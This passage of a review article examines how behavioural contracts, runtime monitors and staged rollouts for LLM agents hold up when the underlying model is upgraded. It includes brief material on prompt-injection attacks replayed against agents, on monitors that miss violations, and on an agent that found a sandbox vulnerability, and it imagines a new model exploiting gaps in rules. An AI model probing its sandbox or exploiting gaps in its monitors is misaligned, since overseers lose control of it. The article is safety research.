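Bhardwaj also highlights the condition γ > α, which keeps the mean drift below 1. This adds nothing in practice, because the score is defined to lie between 0 and 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the equation allows values outside that range. In their follow-up, they describe the drift equation as "carried, not tested" and do not try to estimate α, γ or σ from data.

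### What an upgrade does to the limit

Even if the equation is right, its limit applies only to the agent whose α and γ the operator has measured. Suppose the refund agent has α = 0.05 and γ = 0.25, and its mean drift has settled at 0.2. The provider then replaces the model, and the new one strays three times as fast, so α rises to 0.15. If the corrections stay the same, the long-run mean becomes 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The drift moves towards this level gradually:

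m(t) = 0.6 − 0.4e^(−0.25t)

| Time units after the upgrade | Mean drift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.58 |

A short test after the upgrade would underestimate the problem because the drift moves less than a quarter of the way to its new level in the first time unit.

To bring the long-run mean back to 0.2, the shop needs γ = 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, three times the old value. If γ rose to 0.75 after four time units, the drift would fall from 0.45 to about 0.26 over the next two. But an operator can't set γ directly, because it depends on how often the harness checks the agent, what the corrections are, and how well the model responds to them.

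An upgrade can also change how well a model responds to correction. In Bhardwaj's tests with twelve-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered after every correction, but Llama 3.3 70B recovered half the time and Mistral Large 3 recovered 17 percent of the time. If a new model drifted at the same rate as the old one but responded to correction half as well, γ would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 and the long-run mean would double to 0.4.

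### How much correction a limit requires

An operator will usually want to limit how often drift becomes excessive, and not just its average. Under the equation, the drift eventually varies around α/γ in a bell curve with variance σ²/(2γ). The probability that it exceeds its mean by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). To keep drift below a limit D_max with probability at least 1 − ε, Bhardwaj sets η to D_max − α/γ and this probability to ε. Rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

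D_max² γ² − (2αD_max + σ² ln(1/ε))γ + α² = 0

The larger solution is the amount of correction required. With α = 0.05, σ = 0.05, D_max = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, it is 0.172. This figure is cautious, because if the equation holds exactly, drift would exceed the limit less than 1 percent of the time, not 5 percent.

Bhardwaj also offers a shortcut:

γ ≈ α/D_max + σ√(2 ln(1/ε)) / (2D_max)

For the same values, the shortcut gives 0.222. It does not follow from the quadratic. When σ is small, the second term should be σ√(α ln(1/ε)/D_max³), which depends on α. The shortcut can therefore be wrong in either direction, as these examples with σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05 show:

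| Natural drift rate, α | Limit, D_max | γ from the quadratic | γ from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.411 | 0.422 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.230 | 1.056 |

Operators should use the quadratic, since it takes no more data. In the last row, the shortcut gives less correction than the framework's rule requires.

### Nearly 2,000 sessions on seven models

Bhardwaj tested the framework in 1,980 sessions with models acting as financial advisers.

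| Experiment | Sessions | Models | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 420 | 7 | Six turns, with and without a contract |
| Long sessions | 240 | 4 | Twelve turns, with and without a contract |
| Attacks | 720 | 4 | A user tries to mislead the agent at turn 3 |
| Removing parts | 600 | 4 | Five versions of the contract |

In the comparisons, only the agents with a contract had its rules in their prompts, and the harness asked only those agents to try again after a soft violation. Any difference could therefore come from reading the rules, the corrections, or both. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply met the constraints, including in its own sessions when it was one of the models tested. Bhardwaj describes a plan to compare its judgments with a human expert's on 100 sessions, but gives no figure for their agreement.

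In the headline result, agents with a contract averaged 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, depending on the model, while those without one averaged 0 to 0.3. Average soft compliance was 83 percent with a contract and 98 percent without. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen, just as software tests expose existing bugs.

However, the low figures for agents without a contract supposedly come from running the same checks on the recorded sessions afterwards. If the checks worked, those agents really did break fewer soft rules. Bhardwaj and colleagues later said instead that the baseline detects almost no soft violations "by construction", because an unmonitored agent cannot report them. In that case, the result shows only that a monitor finds more violations when it is on. Under either explanation, the result is not evidence that contracts improve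 behaviour.

The results for hard constraints are more encouraging but modest, with average compliance of 97.3 percent with a contract and 96.1 percent without one. Only Mistral Large 3 (from 83.8 to 88.2 percent) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 91.4 to 94.6 percent) improved significantly. The harness logged hard violations without trying to correct them, so the improvement may come mainly from the models seeing the rules.

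These percentages give the average share of hard constraints that held. They also differ from p in the definition of satisfaction, which measures how often every hard constraint holds for a whole session. Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 hard violations per six-turn session under its contract, so its 88.2 percent is not the share of its sessions without violations.

In the experiment with attacks, agents with a contract still met at least 91 percent of their hard constraints after every type of attack, with every model. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points. Bhardwaj reports no comparable figures for agents without a contract, so the models may have resisted the attacks on their own.

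Putting the rules in the prompt also triggered the content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, which ran all the models. The filter initially blocked 40 to 60 percent of legitimate sessions because it reacted to contract terms such as "prohibited" and "session termination". Bhardwaj chose a less restrictive filter and softened the wording. A provider that tightened its filter could therefore stop an agent from working over the wording of the agent's contract, even if the model stayed the same.

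### Did the corrections reduce drift?

The twelve-turn sessions were meant to test the drift equation. If an agent starts below its long-run level, the equation predicts that its average drift will rise fastest at the beginning and then level off. GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by turn 12. The other three models also drifted more in the second half of the session.

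Bhardwaj concludes that the results confirm the equation, because the equation explained 49 to 75 percent of the variation and no model's average drift exceeded 0.264. But a score that was still rising at turn 12 does not show where it would have stopped. The study also had no comparison group, since the software did not calculate drift for agents without a contract.

The experiment that removed parts of the contract is a more direct test. If corrections limit drift, removing them should increase it. The table compares the full contract with a version that had no constraints or corrections and a version that had constraints but no corrections.

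| Model | Mean drift, full contract | Mean drift, no constraints or corrections | Soft violations per session, full contract | Soft violations per session, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 6.07 | 6.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 6.83 | 6.83 |

The figures are identical, which suggests a problem with how the software recorded or reused its measurements. Broken constraints make up part of the drift score, so removing every constraint should have changed it. The models are partly random, so separate sessions should also have differed slightly. Bhardwaj instead takes the equal drift scores as proof that drift monitoring works independently of the constraints. Even if the figures are correct, they show no benefit from the corrections.

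In the experiment, removing the corrections lowered a combined reliability index by about 0.2. The index covers compliance, drift, recovery and performance under stress. Its recovery term has a default weight of 0.20, so much of the drop may come from the formula. The index rose when Bhardwaj removed the soft constraints, because an agent with fewer rules has fewer to break. An operator could therefore raise the score after an upgrade by deleting the rules that the new model breaks.

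None of the 1,980 sessions included a model update, so they could not show whether a contract keeps drift within its limit when α or γ changes. A better test would give all the agents the same rules, correct only half of the agents, and replace the model partway through. It would score every agent with the same checks before and after the replacement.

### Perfect detection on a synthetic benchmark

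AgentAssert also detected every violation in AgentContract-Bench, a set of 200 artificial scenarios that Bhardwaj created. Each scenario is a record of five to eight steps, and no language model runs during the test. The record already includes the values that the contract covers, such as a tone score of 0.4 or whether a reply contains personal data, so the program only has to compare them with the rules.

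The perfect score shows that the program applies its own contract language as intended. Other software has to recognize personal data or rudeness in real text, and the score does not measure how well it does so, a limitation Bhardwaj acknowledges. The reported checking time of under 10 milliseconds per action also excludes the time a model takes to judge tone.

Only 23 of the 200 scenarios contain no violation, so the benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms. It can still catch programming errors. While preparing their follow-up, Bhardwaj and colleagues found two defects that had produced wrong numbers without an error message, including an incorrect divergence term in a drift calculation.

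### Rath's simulations of long interactions

Twelve turns are few compared with months of service. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, considers groups of agents that work together over as many as 1,847 interactions, and proposes an Agent Stability Index to track them. It combines twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | Similar answers to equivalent requests, similar reasoning, confidence that matches accuracy |
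| Use of tools | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose, in what order, and with what inputs |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handover, keeping to assigned roles |
| Limits on behaviour | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, how often people intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. A program averages the measures within each group, then uses the weights to combine those averages into the index over windows of 50 interactions. It reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

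The average can hide a serious failure. If the measure for human intervention fell from 1 to 0 while the other measures stayed stable, the index would drop only to 0.93, which would not trigger an alarm. A refund agent that works alone would also need a different formula, because it has no other agents to coordinate with.

Rath's data all come from 847 simulated workflows, in which drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The success rate was 87.3 percent for stable systems and 50.6 percent for drifting ones, and the drifting systems needed human intervention about three times as often. Rath modelled the systems on the characteristics of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the simulation's own settings to decide which results were correct. The small p-values are therefore evidence that the simulated groups differed, but not that real agents deteriorate.

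The paper is easy to misread on this point because its abstract mentions simulation, while its limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation periods of 18 months. Bhardwaj cites it as a demonstration that agents measurably degrade over time.

The two models also differ in how drift changes over time. It settles at a stable level in Bhardwaj's equation but accelerates in Rath's simulation, where the index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. The late rise in the twelve-turn sessions looks more like acceleration, but those sessions are too short to show which pattern is right.

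Rath suggests three remedies: summarizing old history, sending work to the more stable agents while resetting those that drift, and adding examples of the agent's early behaviour to its prompt. In the simulation, they reduced drift by 52, 63 and 70 percent respectively, and by 81.5 percent when combined. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a shop could test two of the remedies on its refund agent. It could run long practice conversations, reset the history or add early examples in half of them, and compare how often the agent skips the order lookup towards the end.

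## Which parts of a contract survive an update?

The refund agent's contract sets requirements, such as the 200-dollar limit. The agent's approval also rests on evidence, such as a test in which it looked up the order first in 98 percent of runs. If the provider replaces the model, the requirements still apply, but the 98 percent was measured on the old agent. In Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, for example, the contract sets a required compliance rate, and the operator must run new test sessions to find out whether an updated agent meets it. An operator who keeps requirements and evidence separate can carry over the requirements and repeat only the tests. How much testing must be repeated depends on how the contract works.

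### Rules about sequences of calls

ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, checks only the agent's calls and their results, so its verdicts do not depend on the model. Gupta's ToolContractGate compares each call with a contract for its tool, whereas ContrAgent also takes earlier calls into account. ContrAgent can therefore enforce rules such as "look up the order before refunding it" or "make at most two transfers", which an agent can break even when each call would be acceptable on its own.

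A program turns every rule into a small state machine. The machine for the lookup rule starts in a state that forbids refunds, and a lookup moves it to one that allows them. If the agent attempts a refund before the lookup, the harness can block the call, redirect it to a safe alternative or escalate it to a person, depending on what the rule's author chose. The harness also tells the agent which rule it broke and, where possible, what to do next.

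Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels. A written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each field.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
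| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The researchers then switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and kept the same rules. With the procedure in the prompt, the share of forbidden tasks prevented fell from 94 to 45 percent. With ContrAgent it stayed at 98 percent, but the agent completed only 68 percent of the permitted tasks, down from 90. The rules still prevented nearly all forbidden tasks, but they did not make the weaker agent better at the permitted ones. The test covers only one replacement within one product family, but few studies have changed the model under a fixed contract.

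The rules carry over only between models that use the same tools, because they refer to tools and inputs by name.

### A proof with every request

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a mathematical proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is hard.

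The proof concerns the effects of the call. Each tool comes with a model D, a description of every state that a call might lead to. If C is the set of states that comply with the contract, then a call with input i, made in state s, must satisfy

for every state s′: if D(i, s, s′), then s′ is in C

The agent may not know the full current state, so it must prove, for every compliant state that fits what it can see, that no predicted outcome of the call would break the contract. It must also prove that the tool model covers the call. Otherwise, the call would pass automatically, because there would be no predicted outcomes to check.

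Suppose the shop caps the total paid to each customer at 200 dollars, and the agent has already paid 120. In the tool model, the payment service may add up to 5 dollars to a refund. If the agent asks to pay another 70, the worst case is 120 + 70 + 5 = 195 dollars, so a proof exists. If it asks to pay 80, the worst case is 205 dollars, so no proof can exist, even if the customer has persuaded the agent to pay.

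The shop can replace the acting model or the separate program that searches for proofs without changing the test that a request must pass. A weaker model might find fewer proofs, so customers would wait longer, but the shop would not overpay. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for any agent, even a malicious one, if the proof checker is sound, the tool models cover everything the tools can do, the Airlock's records match the world, and the agent has no other way to act.

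Updates to tools can break these assumptions. If the payment company starts adding 15 dollars instead of 5 and the shop keeps the old tool model, the request for 70 dollars still comes with a valid proof, but the customer's total reaches 205. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording which assumption supports which part of the argument, and who is responsible for it. When a payment provider changes its access policy, the shop can then find the contracts that relied on the old policy.

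A contract can also depend on a model other than the agent's. In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a specific model and prompt, both fixed when the parties sign. But a provider could alter or retire this model, just as it could the agent's. Ratings already on record would stand, but new ones might follow a different standard.

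Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their mathematics by computer but leave the practical evaluation to later work. It is still unknown whether agents can find the proofs in time, and what resources this would take.

### Adding up three layers

A third design assumes that some checks will fail and calculates how often. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides safety checks by when the information they need becomes available. The user layer compares the agent's plan with the request and the policies before the agent observes the world. The operational layer checks whether the agent is certified for current conditions, and the functional layer monitors the action as it happens. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

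Their example is a robot that a carer sends to three rooms in a care home. The user layer would reject a plan to enter during rest hours. The operational layer blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way, and the functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. For the refund agent, the layers might check the plan against the shop's policy, confirm that the payment service is working normally, and then follow the payment until it goes through.

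If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then the simplest bound is

probability that the system is safe ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If the three layers hold with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, they fail in 1, 2 and 3 percent of cases. Together, these failures affect at most 6 percent of cases, so the system is safe with a probability of at least 0.94, whether or not the layers fail independently. If a model update lowers the first layer's probability to 0.93, that minimum falls to 0.88. The true probability is higher than the minimum when failures coincide, but it can't exceed that of the weakest layer.

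According to Bensalem and colleagues, the structure of the contract carries over to a new model, but the operator must re-estimate every probability from new runs. This includes layers whose software has not changed, because the operator measured them on the old model's plans. If several layers use the same model, one bad update can weaken them all. A drop of six points in each layer would reduce the guarantee from 0.94 to 0.76.

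For each new estimate, the shop needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a layer works at least 99 percent of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one run fails, it needs 473 in total. The same runs can test all three layers, but three claims with 95 percent confidence each give only 85 percent confidence that all of them are true. The runs also have to be separate sessions. Bensalem and colleagues warn that the steps within a session depend on one another, so 299 steps from ten sessions would not be enough.

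Their paper argues for an architecture and reports no experiments. The bound follows from ordinary probability theory and is only as reliable as the three numbers used to calculate it.

### Probabilities learned from an earlier agent

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, earlier called Pro2Guard, that combines a rule written in advance with an estimate, learned from recordings, of how likely the agent is to break it. An expert defines the unsafe situation, such as leaving the kitchen for too long with the stove on. A program then reduces each moment of the recordings to a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often each combination of facts led to another. While the agent works, the monitor uses these counts to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

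The monitor can therefore act before the agent breaks a rule, but its probabilities describe the agent in the recordings. Suppose 30 recordings of the refund agent each contain a customer who wants more than 200 dollars. The agent asked for approval in 29 of them and tried to pay without it in one. ProbGuard adds one to each count, so that an event missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero, and estimates the risk as

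(1 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 6.25 percent

If a monitor calculates a 6.25 percent chance that an agent will try to pay without approval, and this is the only danger, the probability of staying safe is almost 94 percent. That is above a threshold of 90 percent, so the monitor does nothing. After an upgrade, the new model might try to pay without approval 30 percent of the time. The monitor would still calculate 6.25 percent, because it does not update its counts while running. A fixed limit in the harness would block all of those payments.

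Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini and 30 recordings per task.

| Response when the probability of staying safe is below 90% | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent in its prompt | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment does not show how quickly learned probabilities go out of date. Thirty recordings are far too few for a formal guarantee. The researchers calculate that these tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings for 95 percent confidence that the estimates are within 10 percentage points of the truth. An operator who wanted that guarantee would have to collect new recordings after each model update, but could keep the definition of the unsafe situation.

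Rules can also come from old recordings, with a similar weakness. Xiao and colleagues replayed prompt-injection attacks on 22 models. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks, but with a list of legitimate recipients for each task, cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Rules extracted from recordings of the attacks cut it to 1.7 percent. But the researchers tested these rules on the same attacks, so the lower figure is not evidence of how well the rules would stop new ones.

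### Weakening a guarantee in proportion

Under the assume-guarantee formula, a contract guarantees nothing if its assumption is violated even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues propose robust contracts, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount.

This is straightforward when the assumption and the guarantee are both numbers. Suppose the shop pays refunds in several currencies, and its contract guarantees that no customer receives more than 200 dollars without approval, assuming the exchange rate is correct. If the rate is wrong by 3 percent, the most a customer can receive without approval is 206 dollars, and if it is wrong by 6 percent, 212 dollars. Each percentage point of error raises the maximum by 2 dollars, so the shop can decide how much error to tolerate before it stops the agent.

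Nobody has a comparable measure of distance for most of what a language model reads and writes. "Do not refund the customer" adds only two words to "Refund the customer" but means the opposite, while "Send the money back" shares only one word with it and means almost the same thing. Researchers can certify some models against small changes in wording, but these methods count altered words or parts of words and do not measure how far a plan has changed. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable measure for language does not yet exist. Without one, an operator who edits the refund agent's instructions cannot justify saying that the new text is 2 percent away from the approved one, or that compliance will fall by a proportional amount.

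Even with such a measure, the operator would need to detect large violations and retest the agent. The proposal would only make the guarantee decline gradually until those tests were complete.

### What each kind of update affects

The table applies the division between requirements and evidence to the refund agent. "Holds" means the shop can keep that part of the contract without further work. "Check" means the part needs an inspection or a short test, and "lapses" means the old evidence no longer supports that part.

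| Part of the contract | Model upgraded | Instructions edited | Tools revised | Attacks change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action limits, such as 200 dollars per refund | Check for new ways to make a payment | Holds if the harness stores the limit | Check that the limit covers every tool that pays out | Holds for each payment, but check for repeated claims |
| Ordering rules, such as lookup before refund | Check that the rule recognizes the new model's way of working | Holds if the harness stores the rule | Check the tool names and what counts as a lookup | Holds |
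| Tool assumptions, such as "refunds include no extra charge" | Holds for functions already tested | Holds for functions already tested | Lapses for the revised tool | Check that no outsider has gained control of the tool |
| Compliance rates, such as 98 percent of runs | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses for tasks that use the tool | Lapses for hostile requests |
| Threat assumptions, such as "the detector misses under 1 percent of fraud" | Check whether known attacks work better on the new model | Check, especially if the edit removed a warning | Check whether a new tool brings in text from outsiders | Lapses |

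A rule still applies after its measured compliance rate lapses. The agent must still look up every order, but the shop no longer knows how often it does.

### Where fixed rules fail

A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same call, whichever model made it. In that sense, developers are right when they say a model update doesn't affect fixed rules. But a new model makes different calls, and a rule protects the shop only against the calls its author thought of.

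Xiao and colleagues applied one set of rules to SOPBench recordings from 23 models. False alarms were rare, at under 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the models and 4.5 percent for the worst. The share of violations that the rules caught varied much more, from 55 to 100 percent. They caught 81 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 55 percent for its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The successor also had far fewer violations in the sample, 95 against 420, so the number that escaped fell from about 80 to 43. An operator who assumed that the old detection rate still applied would nevertheless have been badly wrong. (The live test with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a much better result, with 98 percent of forbidden tasks prevented. It used a separate set of runs, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

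Most of the misses occurred because no rule covered the violation. Correcting the program's most influential reading of the recordings raised the overall detection rate only from 75.1 to 75.4 percent.

A more capable model may also find a way around the check. A proof-carrying contract's guarantee covers every agent, but only if the sandbox leaves the agent no other route to the outside world. If the shop tested the sandbox with a weaker agent, those tests are poor evidence that it will contain a stronger one, such as the agent described in Lyu and colleagues' interviews, which found a vulnerability after an hour of trying.

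New tools create gaps in a contract even when the model stays the same. Suppose the payment company adds a store-credit tool, and the shop gives it its own 200-dollar limit. Each tool stays within its limit, but a customer can now receive 400 dollars in total. Ciliberto and colleagues show that separate guarantees for two tools can be combined only if neither tool causes changes that the other's guarantee rules out. A limit on the total also needs a rule that covers both tools. ContrAgent cannot detect that a rule is missing, but it can detect when no session could satisfy two rules at once, for example if one requires a confirmation message in every session and another forbids all messages to customers.

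Some rules were badly chosen from the start, and an update exposes the problem. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Similarly, the refund agent's lookup rule requires it to look up the order but not to use what it finds. The old model may have refused refunds on orders that never shipped, although no rule required it to. A new model could look up such an order, ignore the result and pay the refund without breaking the contract.

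A rule can also be stricter than its author intended. In recordings from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn in 97 to 99 percent of its successful runs. The written policies in all three of the benchmark's fields forbid this. When every rule counted, the model completed none of the tasks correctly in all four attempts. When that one rule was excluded, it completed 59, 26 and 19 percent of tasks correctly in all four attempts, depending on the field. The other models tended to break different rules. A business that enforced such a rule might notice no problem until it switched models and the harness blocked almost everything.

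Ciliberto and colleagues suggest finding bad rules before signing by having a model search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody wants. They have not tested the idea. A shop could repeat the search with the new model before each upgrade, since that model is the most likely to find the gaps it would later use.

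## How can an update be introduced without stopping the service?

Suppose the provider of the refund agent's model releases a successor and plans to retire the current model in three months. The shop receives about 1,000 refund requests a day, so it can't close the service while it tests. It can keep the old version running and introduce the new one in stages: regression tests, shadow mode, a canary release and then a wider release. Each stage tests the new version under more realistic conditions, but from the canary release onwards, a fault can cost money.

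The harness runs the old and new versions side by side. A router assigns each new conversation to one version and keeps it there, so no customer changes agents halfway through a complaint. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for security filters, in which engineers leave each released filter unchanged, add the new version next to it, and reroute requests.

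### Regression tests

In a regression test, engineers run stored requests through the new version to check that it still does what the old one did correctly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of important cases and past failures, rerun automatically after every change to the model, the prompt templates or the search ranking. Engineers then look for broken rules rather than different wording, since two models rarely phrase a refusal the same way. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an update is more likely to break the required output format than to make the reasoning worse. A program can find format errors in minutes.

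An average score can hide a serious failure. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Assurance* that a prompt change may improve 90 percent of cases and harm the other 10. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, therefore group tests by risk and give each group its own threshold. In their example, a coding assistant must pass over 95 percent of its database tests, format every structured output correctly and commit no security violations. They tried the approach by hand with 25 prompts and several Claude models. Results stayed stable for database and authentication tasks but changed more for tasks with structured output. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so some differences could be chance. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day.

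A model that grades the results may overrate the new version. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated campaigns of ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful. The harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the grader overrated the updates by 0.25. A gate that relied on this grader accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. A gate that first compared the grader with a trusted procedure, such as human review, accepted no harmful updates, but even with 5,000 comparisons per measure it failed to accept about a third of the good ones.

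Small losses can also add up over several upgrades. If the shop lets each version comply one percentage point less often than the last, six upgrades can take compliance from 98 to 92 percent, although every comparison passed. Lonkar proposes comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version instead of its immediate predecessor. If the operator has to replace the reference, the loss allowed at that point counts towards the total:

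largest total loss = loss allowed against the current reference + losses allowed at each change of reference

Regression tests cannot reveal faults in situations nobody stored as test cases. They can also miss faults if engineers test a version that differs slightly from the product. At Anthropic, an internal experiment and a display change hid the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, and the company now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

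### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new version receives the same live messages as the old one, but only the old version answers customers and pays refunds. The harness can let the new version look up real orders, since lookups don't change anything. But when the new version tries to issue a refund, the harness has to intercept the call, record the amount and return a simulated confirmation.

Running the new version on live requests without acting on its decisions shows how it handles this week's customers, including complaints that aren't in any stored test. If it would have paid on 70 percent of requests and the old version paid on 60 percent, staff can read the cases where the two disagreed before the new version pays anyone.

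Shadow mode can't show how customers react to the new version, because they see only the old version's replies. Suppose the old agent asks for a photo of a broken kettle, while the new one would have offered a refund immediately. Once the customer sends the photo, the new version is responding to a conversation it would not have had. Comparisons are therefore most reliable for the first decision in each conversation. Simulated confirmations also hide problems with real payments. Running two models roughly doubles the model bill.

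### Canary release

A canary release gives the new version real authority over a small share of the work, for example 5 percent of requests, or 50 a day. Lonkar also suggests limiting its customers, tools, number of tool calls or budget. Without a budget limit, 50 refunds of up to 200 dollars could cost 10,000 dollars a day, so the shop might cap the new version's payments at 1,000.

Lonkar thinks shadow mode or human approval may suit an agent that changes records better than a simple split of live traffic. At first, a person could approve each payment the refund agent makes. The agent could then pay up to 20 dollars alone, and later up to 200. The shop should decide in advance what will end the trial and who has the authority to end it. If engineers edit the agent during the canary, the count starts again because the earlier results belong to a different version.

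The canary shows how customers react and what tool calls actually do. A fair comparison uses the old version's results from the same week, since a sale or a faulty product can change the requests. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) separates signals that are available immediately from those that depend on learning the correct answer. The shop can see a missing order lookup within seconds but may not discover a fraudulent claim for weeks, so a six-day canary could end before the first fraud report arrives.

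### What 300 clean runs can prove

After six days, the canary has handled 300 requests. Suppose the new version looked up the order first every time. As with the three-layer contracts, about 300 independent runs without a violation support only a claim that the rate is below about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In general, n clean runs still allow a rate of up to

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 1,000 requests a day, a rate just under 1 percent would mean nearly ten violations a day.

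| True violation rate | Chance of 300 clean runs | Violations at 1,000 requests a day | Clean runs needed to rule the rate out | Days of canary at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10 a day | About 300 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1 a day | About 3,000 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 1 every ten days | About 30,000 | 600 |

Ten curt replies a day may be tolerable, but sending one customer's personal data to another every ten days is not. A version that leaked data that often would still pass the 300-run test 97 percent of the time, and no canary of reasonable length can rule out such a failure. The shop has to prevent it with a gate that works whatever the model does, or limit the damage from each occurrence. Engineers can also try to provoke the failure with hostile requests. This may expose a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often the failure would occur in normal use.

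Checking the results daily raises the risk of a false alarm, as repeated testing always does. Lonkar recommends either a method designed for repeated checks or a fixed operating rule, such as ending the canary at the first hard violation.

### Wider release and rollback

The shop can then raise the new version's share to 25 percent and later to 100, which exposes it to rarer requests, heavier loads and more attackers. Claude Code's forgetfulness bug, which appeared only in sessions resumed after a long break, got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and internal use. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the cause. For changes that might make Claude Code less capable, the company has promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays at one stage for a while.

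A slower rollout of OpenAI's sycophantic update would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have caught the fault sooner, because the small-group trial lacked suitable measurements. OpenAI now plans to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to add a volunteer test phase in some cases.

If a fault appears, rollback sends new conversations back to the old version. Lonkar says the operator should have the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions, the routing settings and a way to restore stored data ready for this. Changing the model name back will not be enough if the new agent saved its case notes in a format that the old one can't read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, requires a successful rollback test before full deployment.

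Rollback does not recover money or erase messages that the new version has already sent. The shop could wait a day before sending the new version's payments, so that it can still cancel them. The shop also needs a separate procedure for correcting mistakes in payments already sent.

Rolling back can also lose improvements. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared models that judge whether documents answer a search query. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the old model's correct judgments, while rolling back lost 21.8 percent of the new model's. Once the provider retires the old model, the shop can't roll back to it, so the shop needs to test another available model as a fallback before then.

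### Governed Capability Evolution

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests a complete staged process. The candidates are new versions of software that makes a simulated robot arm grasp, align and place objects, so the results do not directly concern language-model agents. Every candidate goes through registration, screening, a sandbox, shadow mode, activation under set conditions, monitoring and, if necessary, rollback. Screening uses four compatibility measures, which the table applies to the refund agent.

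| Measure | What it examines | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Whether the existing system can use the new version without changes | The agent leaves out the reason code that the payment tool requires |
| Policy | Whether the current rules cover everything the new version may do | The agent needs a store-credit tool that has no spending limit |
| Behaviour | How success, speed, retries, violations, anomalies and recoveries differ from the old version | The agent settles more claims but keeps repeating failed payments |
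| Recovery | Whether the operator can still stop the new version, use a fallback or reload the old one | The old agent cannot read the new agent's case notes |

Screening stopped 18 of 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 harmless ones. It caught all six candidates with an interface fault, all six that requested wider permissions and all six that behaved worse. The six it missed were marginal candidates that scored only slightly below the harmless ones.

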